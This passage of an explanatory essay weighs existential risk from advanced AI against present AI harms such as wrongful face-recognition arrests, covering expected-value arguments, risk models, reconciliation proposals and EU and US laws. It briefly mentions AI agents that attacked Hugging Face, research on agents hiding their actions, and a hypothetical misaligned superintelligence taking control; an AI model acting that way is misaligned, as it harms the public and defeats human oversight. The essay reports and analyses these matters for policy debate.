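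A $100 alarm that prevents a $10,000 loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1%. If the loss would be $1 million, a chance above 0.01% is enough.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers had claimed to aim for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price thinks the standard for AI should be stricter than NASA's target because eight billion lives are at stake. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk from AI.

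Price concludes that the two sides of the debate don't have the same burden of proof. Hospitals test many people with chest pains who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. In the same way, anyone who wants to dismiss existential risk has to be extremely sure, and has to allow for being wrong. Price thinks the editors of Nature, who dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering in 2023, had nothing like the expertise to be that sure, and he calls their attitude "little short of reckless".

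Thorstad seems to say the opposite. He thinks the unprecedented attention governments have given to existential risk requires a strong argument, and he finds the argument from power-seeking too weak. Both can be right, because they are discussing different decisions. A weak argument may be enough to justify paying some investigators, just as slight chest pain is enough to justify a test, but larger measures need stronger evidence, as surgery does.

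Price's principle gives a reason not to ignore future risks, but it doesn't show that they should come before present harms. Price himself says we can care about both, since any sensible regulation of AI has to deal with both. His comparison with hospitals also depends on false alarms doing little harm. Hiring a few safety researchers costs little, but stopping AI for twenty years could lead to many deaths if AI would otherwise have cured common diseases, so stopping it should require a stronger case.

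### Whether tiny probabilities would decide everything

If a large enough loss can make up for any small probability, the most extreme story takes priority. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with magical powers and give you a trillion times what it contains. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you admit even a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, the promise is worth a thousand wallets on average. So you should apparently hand yours over, and if you refuse, he can promise more.

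Price accepts that this worry is reasonable but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. In two surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad were 5% to 10%, depending on the survey and the question. No experts support the mugger's claim, and you would have no more reason to believe him than a stranger who promised the same reward for keeping your wallet.

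That addresses how likely the disaster is, but not how likely a particular person is to prevent it. Even if the risk is 5%, one donation may lower it by only a billionth of a percentage point. Bostrom's calculation relies on multiplying reductions almost as small by 10¹⁶ lives.

Counting only people now alive largely solves this problem, because it limits how many lives anyone can claim are at stake. Bostrom's reduction in existential risk of a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives on his count, but only 80 of the eight billion people now living. If bed nets save a life for $5,000, the reduction would be a better buy only if it cost less than $400,000. Longtermists can't set such a limit without deciding that some future people don't count.

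Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain size. This is a problem when many people act together. If a thousand researchers each lower the risk by one in a million, each could dismiss her own effect as too small to count. Together they lower it by one in a thousand, the reduction worth $4.4 trillion to Americans.

### If later centuries are dangerous too

Thorstad's best-known objection grants longtermists their moral views and disputes their arithmetic. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century has the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

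value of the future = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last much longer than that. At a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999 centuries. People who think the danger is high therefore have to accept that the future they want to save is probably short.

In this model, removing a given fraction of this century's risk is worth the same fraction of one century, whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk saves twice as many of the people now alive as halving a 10% risk, but the survivors then face a more dangerous future. If each century were more valuable than the last, reducing risk would be worth more, but how much more would depend on the level of risk, with higher risk making the reduction less valuable. For example, if value grew in proportion to time, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be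 worth half a century when r is 20% and five centuries when r is 2%.

Longtermists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", which a civilization might survive by learning to control its technology. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Cutting this century's risk to 18% is then worth 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. Thorstad doesn't think there is good evidence for such a fall in risk. Some people expect well-designed advanced AI to protect humanity from later dangers, which could explain the fall, but such a system doesn't exist.

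He makes a related criticism of Bostrom's calculation. Giving humanity even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years would require keeping the risk to about two in a million per century for ten million centuries. If the present risk is near 20% per century, as many longtermists believe, this seemingly tiny improvement means cutting the risk by a factor of about 100,000. People today may be able to make their own century safer, but they can hardly guarantee such low risk hundreds of thousands of years from now.

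Thorstad also objects that calculations about one danger often ignore all the others. In one well-known estimate, a $250 billion programme against biological threats would save years of life for $18 to $50 each. He calculates that if humanity faces a total risk of 20% per century, each year of life would cost $7,100 to $20,000, because something else would probably kill many of the future people the programme was meant to save. If the total risk is 1% per century, the original figures hardly change.

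These are serious problems for the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than anything else. But they barely change the calculation for people now alive, since someone who is forty in 2026 won't live to see the dangers of the 2200s. For her, a higher risk this century is a stronger reason to reduce it. Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk may still be valuable, and a tenth of a century's worth of human life is a great deal.

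### Not knowing which actions help

Work meant to make AI safer can also make things worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that taught a simulated figure to do a backflip, began as safety research and later helped make chatbots profitable. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has done more harm by speeding up its rivals than good by improving their safety.

Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The average reduction is then 0.02 points, which shrinks the $4.4 trillion to about $880 billion. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the programme is worth nothing. If the chance of lowering the risk is 45% and the chance of raising it is 55%, it would be worth paying about $440 billion to stop the programme.

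The difficulty of foreseeing long-term effects, which philosophers call cluelessness, is a bigger problem for longtermists than for others because they claim to improve the future over thousands or millions of years. A programme for people alive today only has to help for a few decades, and people can watch some of its effects and change course. They can also start with measures that are unlikely to backfire. For example, it is hard to see how finding out why agents attacked Hugging Face would make a takeover more likely. Paying a company to build a more powerful model for researchers to study is much riskier.

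### Estimates without a track record

No global catastrophe of the kind Shulman and Thornley describe has ever happened, so nobody can check their probabilities against past cases. They admit that the estimates for AI are the most speculative. For pandemics, they can use historical evidence, which doesn't exist for advanced AI. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad occur about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, even if no pandemic could ever end civilization.

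Price replies that people often have to decide without good statistics, and that Challenger's engineers had no large trials either. But the engineers had designed the parts that worried them and knew how those parts behaved in the cold. Nobody knows the design of the first advanced AI, so both its critics' and its defenders' estimates deserve less trust.

Distrust of an estimate lowers it by less than people may expect. Suppose someone hears that the risk is 10% and is 90% sure that this is a hundred times too high. Her own estimate should be:

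0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1.09%

The result is about nine times lower than the original, not a hundred times, because most of the risk comes from the small chance that the experts are right. To use the lower rows of the table of values, she would have to be almost certain that they are wrong. This is Price's point about the burden of proof in numerical form. But the formula works only if her 10% trust in the experts is reasonable. If she would give 10% to any alarming claim that sounded scientific, anyone who could make such a claim could exploit her.

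### What present victims are owed

A large expected benefit doesn't cancel a debt, such as any compensation Fargo owes Lipps. Müller and Spielkamp object to trading basic rights for benefits elsewhere, and their objection applies to the calculation for people now alive as well as to longtermism, since both add up benefits across millions of people.

Some philosophers reject that kind of addition and compare people one at a time. The $4.4 trillion programme is worth about $13,000 to each American, while Lipps is asking for $10 million. On this view her claim comes first, however many people would benefit from the programme. Defenders of the programme can reply that 340,000 people would die without it, on average, and that each of them would lose more than Lipps did. An old dispute about risk, which AI doesn't settle, is whether those people have a strong claim now, before anyone knows who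 they are, or only a thousandth of one.

Compensating people already harmed by AI first would rarely use up the money. If American cities paid $10 million to each of the 16 people known to have been wrongly arrested, the total would be $160 million, less than a thousandth of the cost of Shulman and Thornley's programme. Duties to people now alive can also be reasons to reduce future risks, since a reckless gamble with advanced AI would wrong the people it endangered.

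### If advanced AI arrives within a decade or two

The date changes which of these arguments matter. Government economists value a later benefit less, partly because people prefer to have things sooner and partly because they could invest the money in the meantime. US agencies commonly use rates between 2% and 7% a year. The table applies two of these rates to the $4.4 trillion.

| When the danger comes | Value today at 3% a year | Value today at 7% a year |
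|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $3.3 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| In 20 years | $2.4 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| In 50 years | $1.0 trillion | $150 billion |

Shulman and Thornley calculate that if a catastrophe threatened in 2035, about 80% of the American years of life at stake would belong to people who were alive in 2025. If it threatened in 2100, the share would be much smaller, and the case for prevention would depend largely on how much voters cared about people not yet born. So if the forecasts of advanced AI in the 2030s are right, the case hardly depends on longtermism, and Thorstad's calculations about distant centuries matter much less. People would still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone knows how to prevent it.

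Money is also less useful if the danger comes soon. A research institute that takes five years to build can't help with a danger that arrives in three, and hurried spending is more likely to go to projects that don't work or that backfire.

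## Where do the two concerns call for the same measures, and where do they compete?

Someone could accept the whole case for putting future risks first and still give the next grant to people working on present harms, because ranking problems by how bad they are doesn't show how much of each one another million dollars, inspector or hour of legislative time would remove.

### What the next million buys

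Suppose a town faces two dangers. There is a 1% chance each year of a flood that would kill 500 people, so floods kill five people a year on average. A badly designed road junction kills one person every two years. The flood is ten times the bigger problem, but the council has to decide what to do with its next $1 million:

lives saved per year = average deaths per year × share of them that the money prevents

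Raising the river wall would prevent 2% of the flood deaths, which saves 0.1 lives a year. Traffic lights would prevent half the deaths at the junction, which saves 0.25 lives a year, so the junction should get the money. Once it has traffic lights, another $1 million spent there might save only 0.05 lives a year, so the wall should get that million, and the council can make this switch without changing its mind about which danger is worse.

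The best use of the next AI grant depends partly on what others already fund. If foundations already pay for most of the promising research on controlling advanced AI, the next grant might do more good by paying lawyers for people arrested after false facial recognition matches. If dozens of groups already do that legal work and only a few people study how AI agents hide their actions, the grant should probably go to those researchers.

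The calculation is much harder for advanced AI than for the town. Detroit can estimate from its own record how many wrongful arrests a rule prevents, but nobody has measured how much a research grant reduces the risk of losing control of AI. The possible loss is also so large that even a tiny reduction in the risk could be worth more than traffic lights or lawyers. Two people who agree on the method can therefore still give the money to different causes.

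Whether the two concerns compete also depends on which resource they need. New donors can add money, but a legislature can't add many days to its session. The two concerns may also need different experts, since an engineer who can study the inner workings of a language model may be of little use to a court deciding whether police should have arrested someone.

### How present harms could feed existential risk

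The choice would matter less if work on present harms also lowered existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" type, one abrupt event, such as a misaligned superintelligence taking control, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the "accumulative" type, many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, society might keep working smoothly without people in charge.

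Her main example is a catastrophe in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, hospitals and communications fail, people who no longer trust official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

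Kasirzadeh supports this thought experiment with systems analysis, which researchers have used to study blackouts and financial crashes. That work shows that small faults can spread through connected systems and sometimes push them past a point where they change abruptly. It doesn't show that AI's harms would combine this way, and Kasirzadeh leaves simulations and probability estimates to later research.

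The claim that the collapse would be permanent has the least support. Civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, so trouble in one region can quickly spread to all the others, as Covid did. But the same connections helped countries share research and vaccines, and world output had passed its 2019 level by 2021.

Even if she is right, her argument supports only some work on present harms. She notes that not all social risks have existential implications. Attacks on power grids and the loss of any shared source of news fit the scenario well. Rights violations are also part of it, but 16 known wrongful arrests are very unlikely to bring down a state. Such arrests should be prevented because they put innocent people in jail, and the risk of civilizational collapse adds little to that reason.

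Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) also link the two concerns, arguing in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI no more advanced than the systems of 2022 could be an "existential risk factor". This is Toby Ord's term for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers.

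A race for better AI could raise tension between nuclear powers and make a first strike more likely. Recommendation systems that spread false claims about vaccines could make people less willing to cooperate in the next pandemic, and AI might help someone design the germ that starts it. False claims spread the same way could delay action on climate change. Companies that cut corners on safety while racing might still do so when they build advanced AI.

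The evidence is better for the first step in each of these chains than for the last. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research on the spread of AI surveillance and online disinformation, but rely on plausible reasoning to connect these to a catastrophe. Some links also look weak. For example, they cite an estimate that training one language model released about 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is less than a hundred-millionth of a year's world emissions, though companies now train much larger models.

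They also diagram the links between these factors and the six dangers they consider. Tension between states affects five of the dangers, while AI surveillance affects only one, a permanently repressive regime. They call conclusions from the diagram "speculative at best", which is fair because five weak links can matter less than one strong one. They also mostly leave out AI's benefits, so their paper can't show whether present AI raises or lowers existential risk overall. For example, if AI helped researchers design vaccines faster, that might or might not make up for the harm from false claims about vaccines.

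Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give someone who cares mainly about existential risk a reason to work on relations between the United States and China, but much less reason to work on discrimination in hiring, which they don't link to that risk.

### Proposals to end the quarrel

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) proposed that "presentists" and "futurists" who care about AI's effects on society join forces as "societalists". Their opponents would be researchers who want to build AI for its intellectual interest alone. Societalists could persuade more researchers to care about the effects of their work, study technical faults that any AI might have, and shape policy together. For example, officials who learn about AI to regulate present systems should be better prepared to regulate later ones. Baum favored often starting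 with present issues, because researchers and politicians are more willing to consider them.

Baum acknowledges that to people who care most about the distant future, present racial bias may matter little compared with an AI that transforms civilization. He finds this ironic, since concern for future generations and opposition to racism both come from the belief that all people matter equally. Even a foundation run entirely by societalists would have to choose between the two concerns if it had only one grant to give. The opponent Baum says both groups share is also harder to find in 2026, when few AI companies would say that the effects of their products are not their concern.

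In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) make the more modest argument that people worried about the long term should take an interest in present issues, because the policies, research directions and partnerships that develop now could affect what happens later. They add that people worried about the present could use the first group's forecasts and its planning for different outcomes. These are good reasons for the two groups to read each other's work, but they don't settle how to divide funding between the two concerns.

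Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons and leave the argument about those reasons for later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about in this way. Stix and Maas warn that if the two camps act as though only one of them can have politicians' attention, politicians may start to see both as ordinary interest groups.

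Stix and Maas cite historical cases in support. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped make possible the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, Stix and Maas suggest, lost a chance to shape policy. A few cases can't show that unity explains the different outcomes. The scientists who opposed missile defences also wanted the same outcome, while people with different concerns about AI may want different laws.

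Such an agreement could pass measures that would fail separately. Suppose that 45 of 100 legislators want audits of AI developers, 40 want anti-discrimination duties, and 25 are in both groups. Neither measure has a majority on its own. A joint bill gets 60 votes if everyone who wants one measure will accept the other, but only 25 if legislators reject any bill containing a measure they don't want.

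Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend ordinary risk management for AI. A chemical company can guard against spills this year while preparing for changes that threaten its whole business. Similarly, people could rate each danger from AI by likelihood and impact, then respond in proportion. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate extinction from runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and discrimination as extremely high in likelihood but lower in impact.

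Much of the dispute is about where on the chart these dangers belong. Such a chart ranks problems rather than actions, so the town council could use one and still spend its million badly. The method Sætra and Danaher draw on also covers how much better each risk could be controlled, which is closer to what the council needs to know.

Sætra and Danaher accept that some critics would refuse to take part. They quote Emily Bender's view that people who worry about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and mention that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres link longtermism to eugenics. Someone who agrees with these critics may think that even putting extinction on the chart helps an agenda she opposes. Sætra and Danaher think such critics might still join a limited alliance on audits or on bans on military AI.

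Michele Loi, who wrote the AlgorithmWatch paper with Müller and Spielkamp, objects to the longtermist arithmetic. All three agree that work on present accountability and research on long-term safety could inform each other, but they call the two perspectives "structurally at odds" as long as extinction outweighs every present harm in that arithmetic. Those who count only people alive today face less of a conflict, since they may well find that a present harm should get the next dollar.

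### Four measures, tested against both concerns

The two sides don't have to agree on a general theory to find out whether they want the same law.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on the risk from advanced AI | What the two concerns compete for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and outside audits | Helpful if reports cover harm to individuals | Helpful if auditors can examine unreleased models | Auditors' time |
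| Anti-discrimination duties | Directly helpful | Small and indirect | Time in legislatures and agencies |
| Limits on training the largest models | Little effect on AI already in use | Possibly large | Political effort, and the benefits of better models |
| Restrictions on openly released models | Mixed | Probably helpful, but disputed | Control over dangerous models, against independence from a few companies |

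Incident reporting and outside audits have the widest appeal, because people with either concern need facts that companies and agencies would rather not disclose. Maryland police hid a face match from the court that issued a warrant. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

How much the two concerns overlap here depends on what a law counts as an incident. California's 2025 law on large developers defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A wrongful arrest falls far below that threshold. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

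A legal power to demand records can serve both concerns at once, but even under a broad law the two would compete for staff. Suppose an agency has ten auditors who each work 45 weeks a year, or 450 weeks in all. If auditing a leading AI developer takes 60 weeks and checking a hiring program takes five, each developer audit uses time that could have gone to checking twelve hiring programs.

Anti-discrimination duties require an employer, lender or public agency to check whether its software treats some groups worse than others. They would do little to keep advanced AI under control, though Baum hopes the experience they give officials will be useful later. They also wouldn't speed up or slow down its development. People who put existential risk first therefore have little reason to campaign for these duties, and no reason to oppose them unless they take up time needed for another bill.

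Limits on training the largest models could delay advanced AI, but they wouldn't take a face-matching program away from the police or remove an image generator from anyone's computer. Some people might still support limits because of a present harm, the spread of data centres. AlgorithmWatch, which published the paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, investigates this spread into European communities, some of which might welcome fewer data centres. However, Larsen and Dean's proposed cap would move computing power from improving models to serving customers, so companies might build just as many.

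People disagree about restricting openly released models, even within each camp. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the company can't take it back. That is worrying whether the model makes sexual deepfakes or could one day help someone build a weapon. But outside researchers can also test an open model for bias without asking the company's permission, and a hospital or small firm can run it without depending on a few large suppliers. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp count the imbalance of power between companies and the public among their main concerns. Safety researchers also use open models because they can examine how the models work inside.

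A rule about open models could also miss one of the two dangers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Stable Diffusion, an image generator downloadable since 2022, took well under a hundredth of that. Restricting open models above the EU's threshold might stop a dangerous future system from spreading, but it would do nothing about most deepfakes. A ban on programs that undress people in photographs would target one kind of deepfake without limiting the spread of such a system. A legislature could pass both measures, because they don't conflict.

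### Did one set of laws displace the other?

The EU's AI Act covers both concerns. Companies whose AI is used in "high-risk" areas such as hiring, lending, policing and welfare must test their systems, keep records and let people oversee them. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but that July the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, still began in August 2026.

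If a hiring program unfairly rejects a woman in early 2027, these duties will therefore not protect her, though she can still use older laws on discrimination and data protection. Meanwhile, the European Commission can already demand documents from the companies that build the largest models. This seems to fit the distraction argument.

However, the dates alone don't show that one set of rules pushed out the other. When the Commission proposed the delay, it said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that it wanted to make compliance cheaper. Both reasons could have led to the delay even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The same amendment addressed a present harm by banning AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

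The two halves of the Act don't match the two concerns neatly either. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law, both of which critics of present systems have demanded for years.

Illinois added rules for the largest AI developers to its existing rules on present harms. Its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which Stix and Maas mention as a response to public concern, regulates employers' use of AI to judge job interviews. Since January 2026, another law has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate. SB 315 requires audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. It wouldn't apply to a small company that sells hiring software, so it couldn't replace the other two laws. California also has laws on both kinds of risk.

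These cases don't show that rules about future systems displaced rules about present ones, but they don't rule it out either. Illinois might have passed a law on police face matching if legislators hadn't spent time on SB 315. Better evidence would be a record of negotiators giving up one measure to get the other. Researchers could also compare states that passed laws on frontier developers with similar states that didn't, and see whether the first group went on to pass fewer laws on present harms.

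Displacement could also happen after a law has passed, if an agency moved its few technical experts from work on hiring software to frontier models. In the EU, the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities will enforce most of the duties for high-risk systems. Once all the postponed duties apply in August 2028, anyone will be able to compare how many inspectors the Commission and the national authorities have and how many cases they have opened.
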